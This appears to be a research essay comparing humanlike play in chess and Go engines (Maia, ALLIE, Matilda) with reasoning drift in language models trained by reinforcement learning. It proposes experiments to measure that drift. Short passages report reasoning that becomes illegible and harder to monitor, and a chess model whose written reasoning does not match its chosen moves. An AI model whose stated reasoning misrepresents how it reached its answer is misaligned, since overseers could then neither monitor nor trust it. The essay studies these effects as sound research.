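The stronger move overtakes the favourite when its value advantage exceeds λ times the logarithm of the ratio of the two human probabilities. Here the ratio is 6, so this happens when λ is below 0.2 / ln 6, or about 0.11.

Under the same rule, the penalty never rules out a move that humans rarely play, but the move has to be better by enough to offset the penalty. Suppose a move has a human probability of 1 in 10,000, like the estimate for Move 37, and a human favourite has a probability of 30%. At λ = 0.1, the rare move has to be better by 0.1 × ln 3,000 = 0.80 on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, which is 40 percentage points of winning chance. At λ = 0.01, 4 points would be enough.

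### Results in chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues used the exponential formula for Diplomacy. For chess and Go, they kept ordinary tree search, which earlier work had shown to solve approximately the same kind of problem, but with the divergence measured in the opposite direction. The exploration constant in the search formula, c_puct, controls the pull towards the prior. In their version, λ is about c_puct divided by the square root of the number of visits. With their 50 simulated lines, a c_puct of 2 corresponds to a λ of about 0.29.

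They added this search to the Maia models for players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900. For Go, they trained a network on professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. They also played 1,000 games at each setting between the network with search and the same network without it, counting a draw as half a win. These are the results for the 1900 model and the Go network:

| c_puct | Chess: human moves matched | Chess: score against the network alone | Go: human moves matched | Go: score against the network alone |
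|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Lowering c_puct to 2 makes the programs stronger and helps them match more human moves. Lowering it further still adds strength but reduces the match rate. Going from 2 to 0.5 raises the chess program's advantage over the network alone from about 350 Elo to about 490, and lowers its match rate by 1.9 points. The match rates have a standard error of about 0.1 points, so neither the rise nor the fall in match rate is noise.

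The whole distribution of moves also became more humanlike. With c_puct set to 2, the chess model's perplexity fell from 4.22 to 4.13. With c_puct set to 5, the Go network's perplexity fell from 4.01 to 3.89. Jacob and colleagues had to calculate smooth probabilities from the search's values to measure this, because a search of 50 lines sometimes never tries the human's move.

An engine with no human prior matches human moves much less often. Jacob and colleagues tested three KataGo networks, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level, which matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of human moves. The highest of these rates is about 74% of the rate for the network trained on professional games. AlphaGo Zero reached a higher share, 90% or more, but it was compared with a network trained on amateur games.

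### Why more strength can mean more resemblance

Search can improve both strength and closeness to human play because a network that imitates strong players is weaker than they are. According to Jacob and colleagues, Maia's 1900 model plays hundreds of Elo points below the players it imitates, except in very fast games. In Go, networks trained on the games of top experts had not got beyond a middling expert level on online servers. These networks choose moves without the lookahead that human players use, and a little search supplies some of it.

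If this is right, search should help most with players who look further ahead, and it does. The best setting raised the match rate by 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 points for those rated 1500 and 1.1 points for those rated 1900. Search should also help more when players have more time to think. For the 1900 group, the gain was 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. The figure for slow games is uncertain because there were fewer of them, but the gain rose with thinking time for both groups tested.

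The weakest Maia models, by contrast, play slightly better than the people they imitate if they always choose their most likely moves. This is because each player makes different mistakes, and averaging over many players leaves most of them out. Making such a model stronger makes it less like its players. The 1100 model's match rate was already below its starting point at a c_puct of 2, the setting that worked best for the 1900 model.

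### Why search had made Maia worse

These gains seem to contradict McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, who found that search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier test's use of standard engine settings, which are tuned for strength.

Their own results support much of this explanation. With the same three Maia models and the same number of simulated lines, lowering c_puct to 0.5 reduced accuracy by 3.7 points for the 1100 model, 2.3 for the 1500 model and 0.8 for the 1900 model. Too weak a pull towards the human prior therefore lowers accuracy, but not by 5 to 10 points.

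Some of the remainder could come from another setting, the value a search assigns to moves it hasn't tried. A search of 50 lines leaves many moves untried. Some engines treat an untried move as a loss, and others start from the value of the current position and subtract a little. Jacob and colleagues used the average value of the moves already tried. They point out that this choice can affect results even with a lot of search, but they didn't measure how much it affects accuracy.

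### Searching longer where people think longer

The adaptive search that Zhang and colleagues gave ALLIE uses the model's prediction of human thinking time to decide how much to look ahead:

number of simulated lines = c × predicted thinking time, rounded down

ALLIE's search is tuned to average 50 lines per move. The program searches very little in positions where a person would recapture at once, and more in positions where a person would stop to think. ALLIE's value estimates come only from the results of human games.

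Zhang and colleagues tested several versions on Lichess, in 7,483 Blitz games against 2,412 people. They grouped opponents into 200-point rating ranges and, for each range, compared the rating implied by a version's results with its opponents' ratings. The average difference is the calibration error, which would be 0 for a version evenly matched with everyone.

| Version of ALLIE | Human moves matched | Average calibration error | Performance against players rated 1100 | Performance against players rated 2500 |
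|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 55.7% | 127 Elo | 1134 | 2136 |
| 50 lines for every move | 55.9% | 80 Elo | 1180 | 2318 |
| Adaptive search | 55.9% | 49 Elo | 1196 | 2528 |

Adaptive search improved ALLIE's performance against the strongest group by almost 400 points, while its overall match rate rose by only 0.2. Setting the version without search to play like someone rated 2500 and always choose its most likely move raised its performance against that group only to 2260.

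Match rate is a poor guide to strength here because a few moves can decide a game. A player who avoids one losing blunder in a 40-move game changes only 2.5% of the moves but may change the result. The two kinds of search have the same match rate, yet their performances against the strongest players differ by 210 points.

For players rated 2300 and above, ALLIE matched more human moves with adaptive search than without it. For players rated 1100, adaptive search made ALLIE about 95 points too strong, compared with about 35 points without search. This agrees with the Maia results.

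ALLIE also complicates the explanation of Maia's losses, because Zhang and colleagues took their search settings from AlphaZero and still saw no overall loss. The number of lines, the value estimates and the range of players in the test may all matter as much as c_puct.

Some players wrote that ALLIE felt like a human opponent, but they all knew that they were playing a program.

### Learning when to believe an engine

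*Matilda* uses search only to predict human moves. Maia-3, whose parameters stay fixed, proposes its 16 most likely moves. These include the move played in 99.7% of positions even for players rated above 3000. Stockfish then evaluates the 16 moves, and a small network learns a correction δ for each from Stockfish's evaluations, Maia-3's probabilities and the time control. Matilda's probabilities are

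p(a) ∝ (Maia-3's probability for a) · exp(δ(a))

This formula has the same form as the one for KL-regularised search, with δ in place of Q / λ. A fixed λ gives the engine's evaluations the same weight in every position, whereas Matilda learns from human games how closely strong players' choices follow those evaluations. Every δ is zero before training, so any improvement over Maia-3 comes from what the small network has learned.

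Search improved Matilda's predictions only for the very best players. The paper compares two versions trained on the same data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced the average −ln p by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6% for those above 3000. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. Replacing Stockfish with Leela gave similar gains up to 3000, so the result doesn't depend on one engine. The largest gain, 41%, came in positions where Maia-3's first choice failed for tactical reasons and the human avoided it.

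Top players study with engines, so some of the improvement could reflect memorised engine moves. In the paper's Go experiment, however, adding KataGo's search improved predictions by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, and by 2.2% for games from 2025, a difference within the margin of error. The professionals of 2014 could not have copied KataGo, so they must have found some of the moves it favours through their own calculation.

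Matilda's results concern prediction, so they don't show how strongly it would play. They also don't show that search is useless for weaker players, because the model received no engine evaluations for players rated below 2500.

### When strength and resemblance conflict

The Maia and ALLIE results fit the rule that a program tends to become more humanlike as it gets stronger, until it plays about as well as the people it is compared with, and less humanlike after that. A weaker program makes mistakes that those people would not make, so fixing those mistakes makes it both stronger and more humanlike. Once it is better than they are, it can improve further only by choosing moves that they tend to miss.

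The rule is approximate, because two programs of equal strength can make different mistakes. It also doesn't specify how fast the match rate falls. For the KL-regularised programs in chess and Go, the match rate fell little at first, since the human prior blocks unusual moves that are only slightly better. None of these tests included a program that was both tied to a human prior and far stronger than the best human players, where the conflict between strength and human play should be greatest.

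In Diplomacy, where players cooperate, playing like a person can also make a program stronger, because people and humanlike programs find it easier to work with. With λ at 0.1, the KL-regularised program of Jacob and colleagues matched human orders as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker pull towards human play (λ at 0.001), it beat search without a human prior by about 5% on score and about 6% on match rate. Unlike in chess and Go, search didn't clearly raise the match rate above that of imitation.

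The penalty in these experiments acts only when the program chooses a move, so turning λ up restores the human prior exactly. Reinforcement learning changes the network itself, as it did in AlphaGo's second stage, so no setting can restore the prior afterwards. Jacob and colleagues left open how their method would behave when combined with reinforcement learning. One way to find out would be to start several training runs from the same human-trained network, each with a different λ, and plot every checkpoint's match rate against its rating.

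## Applying the measurements to language models trained with reinforcement learning

The results from chess and Go suggest an argument about language models:

1. A system that learns only from results leaves human behaviour once something else scores better.
2. Language models now get a great deal of training that rewards results.
3. Their reasoning will therefore drift away from the ways people reason.

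The argument's weakest point is its unstated premise that reinforcement learning affects a language model in much the same way as self-play affects an engine. A language model's "reasoning" here means its chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers. People can read this text, unlike an engine's search, but it doesn't always show how the model reached its answer.

### Testing the premises

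The findings from games support only a weaker form of the first premise. Agreement with human moves rose for Leela, levelled off for ELF OpenGo and clearly fell only for DouZero, so a system that learns from game outcomes can drift away from human play but doesn't always do so.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how drift can start. Players choose a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. The best strategy is therefore three diamonds. But if the players choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, so two-thirds of winners started with a heart. A model that copies the winners will therefore start with a heart two-thirds of the time, although whenever it starts with a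 diamond it will always play the other two.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions removes this excess caution. In the card game, if each round of training copies the successful games from the previous round, the share of games that start with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. The model stops playing like the people it learned from because their cautious choice made sense only for players likely to make mistakes later.

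The second premise is largely true. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, attribute the recent gains in language models' reasoning mainly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In its simplest form, the model gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning may take up a larger share of training as models grow. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used small chess models to estimate how best to divide computing power between learning from human games and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million.

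Reinforcement learning on language models does not always reward results. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) lists other sources of reward, including human judges, models trained to predict human judgments, and other language models. Rewards from human judges favour what people like, unlike the reward for winning a Go game.

### How the training differs from self-play

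Language models learn first from human text, as the first AlphaGo learned first from human moves. Shen and colleagues explain that training a language model with reinforcement learning alone isn't yet practical, because the number of possible outputs is enormous and a random model would almost never earn a reward.

Experiments that do start from nothing are much smaller. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in which simple agents with a few possible actions learned together from scratch and were rewarded for reaching goals. The agents invented a language-like code of abstract symbols that worked for them but wasn't a human language.

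The learning signal also differs between game engines and language models. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who had been rebuilding AlphaGo, explains that tree search gives the policy network a better target for every move, whether or not the program won. Reinforcement learning on a language model usually treats the whole answer as a single action and rewards or penalises all of it.

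Jang illustrates how inefficient it is to train a program by imitating the winner's moves. In his example, two evenly matched Go programs play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 games because it happened to find one better move in a single game. A program trained to imitate the winner learns something useful from that move and almost nothing from the other 29,999. He adds that such training can still work with millions of games.

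Tree search is hard to transfer to language for two reasons. First, AlphaGo's search formula depends on how often the program has tried each move, and a language model almost never writes the same thought twice. Second, a Go program can estimate who is winning halfway through a game, but nobody has an equally reliable estimate for a half-finished argument. Jang doesn't rule out that some form of search will return.

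In reinforcement learning, a model can learn only from answers it produces. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Jang, gives the example "The sky is …". Suppose an untrained model gives each of 100,000 possible words the same probability. Telling it that the next word is "blue" provides log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits of information. If it guesses a word and learns only whether the guess was right, it gets about 0.00018 bits per guess on average. In practice, reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already writes at least occasionally, which should keep the model's writing fairly close to human text.

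But because the reward covers the whole answer, it can also strengthen habits that have nothing to do with success. If a model switches into another language halfway through a correct solution, the training reinforces the switch too. Over many samples, training should strengthen a harmless habit about as often as it weakens it, but nothing pulls the model back towards ordinary writing.

Developers can keep a language model close to its starting point by penalising departures from the starting model, much like the human prior in KL-regularised search. Some widely used recipes leave out this penalty. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained without it and note that DAPO, the method Sullivan and Koller used, removes it. Even without the penalty, a model may stay close to its starting point. Sullivan and Koller cite Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who argue that reinforcement learning tends to find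 solutions near the starting model.

Finally, most tasks for language models are more open-ended than a board game. A mathematical answer may have dozens of valid derivations, and an essay has no single correct form. These differences support different conclusions, so an analogy with board games can't settle the argument.

### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the starting model

If reinforcement learning only makes a model favor some of the solutions it could already write, the model's reasoning should stay within what it learned from people. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for roughly this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. According to Shen and colleagues, Yue's team found that the starting models matched or beat the versions trained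 with reinforcement learning when k was large.

Training can make a model better when it gets one attempt at each problem but worse when it gets many. For example, suppose a model initially solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it solves one 95% of the time and never solves the other.

| Model | Average on one attempt | Average on 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 99.9% |
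| After reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful if it gets only one attempt, but it no longer finds a solution that the starting model could find.

Shen and colleagues summarise two replies. Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported that models combine skills from pretraining into new ones, and Sun and colleagues (2025) found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. Sullivan and Koller add a study by Liu and colleagues (2025), in which language models developed new behaviour on reasoning tasks that were new to them.

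Shen and colleagues studied the question in chess, where they could see the probability of every legal move. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human Lichess games from 2022, then on examples of reasoning written as sequences of chess moves. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 only if the model found every move of the solution.

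If reinforcement learning merely sharpens the earlier policy, the new probabilities should be proportional to the old ones raised to some power α:

π_after(a) ∝ π_before(a)^α

With α = 2, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. The order of the moves never changes. In a model with 50 million parameters, the best-fitting α reached 1.35 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, so the probabilities did sharpen. But using one value of α for all positions accounted for only about 17% of the change in the move probabilities.

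On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% on a wrong move and almost nothing on the right one. The right move eventually became the model's first choice, although another wrong move still had a large share of the probability.

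This is better evidence about capability than about humanlike reasoning. A move that is new to the model needn't be new to people, and Lichess players solve these puzzles too. Pass@k has a similar limitation because it counts correct final answers. Two models can reach the same answer through different reasoning, and reasoning that the starting model produces once in a thousand attempts may be as strange as a very rare move in Go.

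### Whether the reasoning gets harder to read

The best-known example of odd reasoning comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Sullivan and Koller write that its developers, Guo and colleagues (2025), reported "poor readability and language mixing", including switches between English and Chinese. Penalizing the mixing made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people also switch languages, so the mixing isn't necessarily unhuman.

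Jose (2025) found that leading reasoning models sometimes write passages that look like nonsense within otherwise valid reasoning. Removing those passages made the models perform considerably worse, so the passages evidently helped even though people could not follow them.

Sullivan and Koller tested readability directly, using three small open models: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. They trained each on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions. Some runs used reinforcement learning on final answers, and others used supervised training on the worked solutions, with five random seeds for each combination of model and method. They then cut each model's reasoning at ten points and asked three other small models to guess the final answer without seeing the problem. They counted the reasoning as more legible when these models guessed better.

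| Model | Correct before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Legibility gap | Legibility gap at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The gap is the area between the two legibility curves, and a negative gap means that reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow. For accuracy before training, a response counts as correct if either its first or last answer is correct, because the untrained models often invented new questions after answering.

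Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, while Llama and Gemma had to learn much more. Sullivan and Koller conclude that reasoning drifts away from human language when the task is new to the model. This fits the data, but Qwen is the only model to which the task was familiar, and it also differed from the others in maths ability.

The comparison with supervised training also makes it hard to say how much reinforcement learning changed the writing. Models that imitate worked solutions write like them, so part of the gap may come from the supervised runs becoming more conventional. Measuring the models' legibility in the same way before either kind of training would separate the two effects.

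In Llama and Gemma, reinforcement learning runs with different random seeds also understood one another's reasoning less well than the supervised runs did. Each run seems to have developed its own habits, much as separate AlphaZero runs settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that no fixed limit on drift allows a model to earn the highest possible reward. Their result depends on how they define drift. For each prompt, it is

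the sum over possible outputs of P(output) · ln(P(output) / π(output))

where P is the distribution of human outputs and π is the model's. They average this over prompts. This is the same kind of divergence that Jacob and colleagues used as a penalty, but in the opposite direction. It grows without limit when the model stops producing something that people produce, including their mistakes.

Suppose 60% of people answer a question correctly and 40% give the same wrong answer. A model that gives the wrong answer once in a thousand attempts has a drift of 2.09, and one that gives it once in a million has a drift of 4.85. As the errors disappear, the drift goes to infinity, even if the model reasons exactly like the people who got the answer right. If the divergence were measured in the other direction, the drift would not exceed ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, as the errors disappeared. The theorem therefore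 doesn't show that readable reasoning must reduce performance. Chess and Go engines have partly the same problem when they match fewer human moves because they have stopped blundering.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem could come entirely from the answers. They reply that if people nearly always fail at a task, a model that wrote the reasoning people usually write and then gave the right answer would be using the words in a new way. This argument is more convincing for problems nobody can solve than for problems some people can. Their experiments didn't test the theorem, so the best evidence they cite that keeping reasoning readable lowers performance is the language penalty on DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

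Sullivan and Koller warn that illegible reasoning also makes a model harder to monitor, because people can't easily tell what the model intends or predict what it will do.

The text a model writes can change without an equal change inside the network. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) describes probes that looked for arithmetic errors in a model's activations at successive checkpoints. Reinforcement learning improved the model's first-try accuracy, but the probes detected errors equally well throughout, within noise, at 16 of the 17 layers. The large changes were at the point where the model produces its answer. This is evidence of stability for only one kind of concept in a simple setting, and a model can change how it uses a concept that probes can still decode.

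Readable reasoning can also be misleading. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on chess, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning. When the examples showed only the best move, the final model played well but often wrote reasoning that didn't fit the move it chose. When the examples continued for several moves of best play, the final model had similar strength and its reasoning fit its moves. The reasoning differed because of the examples, since both models went through the same kind of reinforcement learning.

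### The missing chess experiment

No published study appears to have trained a language model on chess with reinforcement learning and compared how often its moves matched human moves before and after the training. Such an experiment would apply a language model's training method to a task where the measurements already work.

Several studies come close to applying these measurements. Shen and colleagues scored their models on puzzles, and Dionisopoulos and colleagues ranked each move with an engine. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports that a chess language model chose Stockfish's top move 9 to 10% of the time at every stage of training. Reinforcement learning taught that model to stop announcing checkmates that weren't there, but not to play better moves. The rate at which such a model matches human moves would show little about drift away from human play, because the model never became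 strong enough to move beyond it.

*ChessArena* (2025) reported that none of the language models it tested, including OpenAI's o3, had won a game against the Maia model trained on players rated 1100. Stronger models now exist, such as QUEEN, which *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) rated more than 600 points above a general-purpose model called SOL. Each model played only 32 games, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is too large to be due to chance.

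The experiment could run as follows:

1. Start from a language model that has learned from human games, like those of Shen and colleagues, and save a checkpoint before and after the supervised stage.
2. Train it with reinforcement learning that rewards solved puzzles or won games, never agreement with people. Save checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. Test every checkpoint on the same human positions, grouped by the players' ratings.
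4. Record the match rate, the probability of the human's move, the share of legal moves and the model's strength against fixed opponents.
5. Score Maia-3 on the same positions as an estimate of the ceiling.
6. Train a control model for equally long on more human games.
7. Repeat everything with several random seeds, with and without a penalty for leaving the starting model.

Blitz games from December 2019 would make a suitable test set. The 2022 games used to test ALLIE and Maia-3 are a poor choice because Shen and colleagues trained on Blitz games from that year. Maia-3's training games are all from 2023 or later, so neither training set includes games from December 2019.

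The checkpoint after the supervised stage is essential because a researcher who compared only the pretrained and final models could wrongly attribute changes from that stage to reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues fitted a simple scaling rule to the change in move probabilities at each stage. The rule explained 40% of the variation after the supervised stage and 56% after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, so by that measure the supervised stage rearranged the model's preferences more.

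Illegal moves can distort the match rate as well. *UniMaia* (2026) replaces each illegal move with a random legal one. Suppose a model matches people on 40% of its legal moves throughout training, while its share of legal moves rises from 80% to 98%. If the random replacements match 3% of the time, the match rate rises from 32.6% to 39.3%, though the model's legal moves are no more humanlike. Reporting the match rate on legal moves separately would avoid this. *UniMaia* also describes "expected accuracy", the average probability that a model assigns to the human's move, which is less sensitive to small changes in the ranking of moves.

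Measuring probabilities takes more computation for a model that reasons first, because its choice depends on the reasoning it happens to write. Shen and colleagues averaged over 128 samples of reasoning per puzzle. Doing that for 10,000 positions and 20 checkpoints would take 25.6 million samples, so a small model is more practical.

The results with Maia and ALLIE suggest that the match rate would rise on players stronger than the model and fall on players it has overtaken. Drift would instead show up in positions with several good moves, if the trained model increasingly chose good moves to which Maia-3 gives a very low probability. Comparing the trained model with the control model would show how much of that change comes from further training of any kind. But the models of Shen and colleagues reason in chess moves, not words, so we would learn little about readability from the experiment.

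### Scoring steps in human solutions

For a language model, the closest equivalent of a human chess move is the next step in a person's written solution. A researcher can show a checkpoint a problem and the first few steps of a person's solution, then ask it to continue. The match rate is the share of cases in which the checkpoint's next step is the same as the person's.

The main difficulty is deciding which steps count as the same, because there is no fixed list of moves. Suppose 50 people calculate 15% of 80. 28 add 10% and 5%, 15 multiply 80 by 0.15, and 7 write a fraction. The best possible match rate is 56%, as in the earlier example with three chess moves. But to calculate that rate, someone first has to recognise that "a tenth is 8, and half of that is 4" and "10% + 5% = 8 + 4" are the same method.

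Another language model could do this sorting, with people checking a sample of its decisions. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly used GPT-4o to look for changes of approach in other models' reasoning. The researchers shuffled the order of the samples and varied the instructions to reduce errors. They tested 20 checkpoints, one every 50 steps, on the same problems each time, and this schedule would also suit this protocol. The sorting model should come from a different developer than the checkpoints, because models from the same developer may share unusual habits.

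A multiple-choice version of the test has a fixed list of options, as chess and Go do. The researcher shows the checkpoint the person's next step and four plausible alternatives from a model trained on human solutions, then records which one the checkpoint gives the highest probability. Random choice scores 20%. However, this version can't detect steps that no person would think of, so it can supplement the open version but not replace it.

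A researcher can also measure the probability the model assigns to the person's own words, which needs no sorting. This score falls when a model changes its style, even if its method stays the same. Averaging over several paraphrases of each step would reduce that problem.

### A ceiling and a scale of skill

The ceiling should come from a model of the same size trained only on human solutions. Such solutions get harder to find every year because recent web pages contain text from language models. Solutions written before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 serve the same purpose as professional Go games played before March 2016.

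Most people who publish solutions have no rating. Programming contests are the best substitute for rated chess and Go games, since some contest sites rate their participants and keep dated copies of their submissions. A researcher can measure a language model's strength by the share of a fixed set of problems that it solves, provided the final checkpoint still fails some of them.

Language models may already have read the human solutions in the test. A checkpoint could then match a person's steps from memory, and the match rate would not measure how it reasons. The test therefore needs problems that appeared after the model's training data ended, and the ceiling model's training data must also be older than the problems. People need to solve these new problems without a language model's help, probably under supervision.

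A language model's match rate also starts close to the ceiling, because the model has already learned to imitate people. The rate has less room to rise than AlphaZero's did, so it will probably fall somewhat whatever the training does. How quickly it falls, and on which problems, is more informative than the fall itself. As in chess, steps where the person made an error belong in a separate group.

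The order of learning is the hardest test to apply to language models. AlphaZero learned material, king safety and openings during the run that the researchers measured, but pretraining text exposes a language model to most human skills before reinforcement learning begins.

### Probing checkpoints and asking people

AlphaZero began with random weights, so an untrained network was a good baseline for its probes. For language models, the natural baseline is the checkpoint just before reinforcement learning. Researchers could fit the same probes to that checkpoint and to later ones, as in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, for concepts such as whether a step contains an error or whether the model is close to an answer. They could then strengthen or remove the matching activations at each checkpoint to test whether the model still uses those concepts.

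Measuring legibility takes at least two kinds of score. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how long the reasoning is, how often it repeats itself and how often it changes direction, and tests whether a weaker model can finish a partial solution. These scores can conflict, because a long, repetitive solution may be easy to continue and a short one may leave out a step the reader needs. Human readers should also try to finish the partial solutions, because a weaker language model may understand shorthand that people don't.

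Chess again provides an example of how to use blind judgments. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) tested LLAMIA, a chess language model that had no training on human moves, against 12 players rated at least 1700. The players identified it as a program in 39% of trials and rated it about as humanlike as Maia. They identified a second version, LLAMIA-Verb, which worked from verbal summaries, 72% of the time. As with experts' remarks about Go moves, these rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same players mistake a human opponent for a program.

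To apply the test to written reasoning, researchers would give experts unlabelled solutions from people and from several checkpoints, in random order. Experts could easily recognise a language model by its layout or recurring phrases, even if its method was ordinary, so an editor who doesn't know the source should first rewrite each solution as a plain outline of its steps. The experts would then estimate the probability that a person devised each method and judge separately whether it is correct.

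Experts will probably recognise some outlines as a model's even at the starting checkpoint, before any reinforcement learning. If they identify 60% of the starting checkpoint's outlines and 75% of the final checkpoint's, and mistake the same share of human outlines for a model's both times, only the 15-point rise can be attributed to the training in between.
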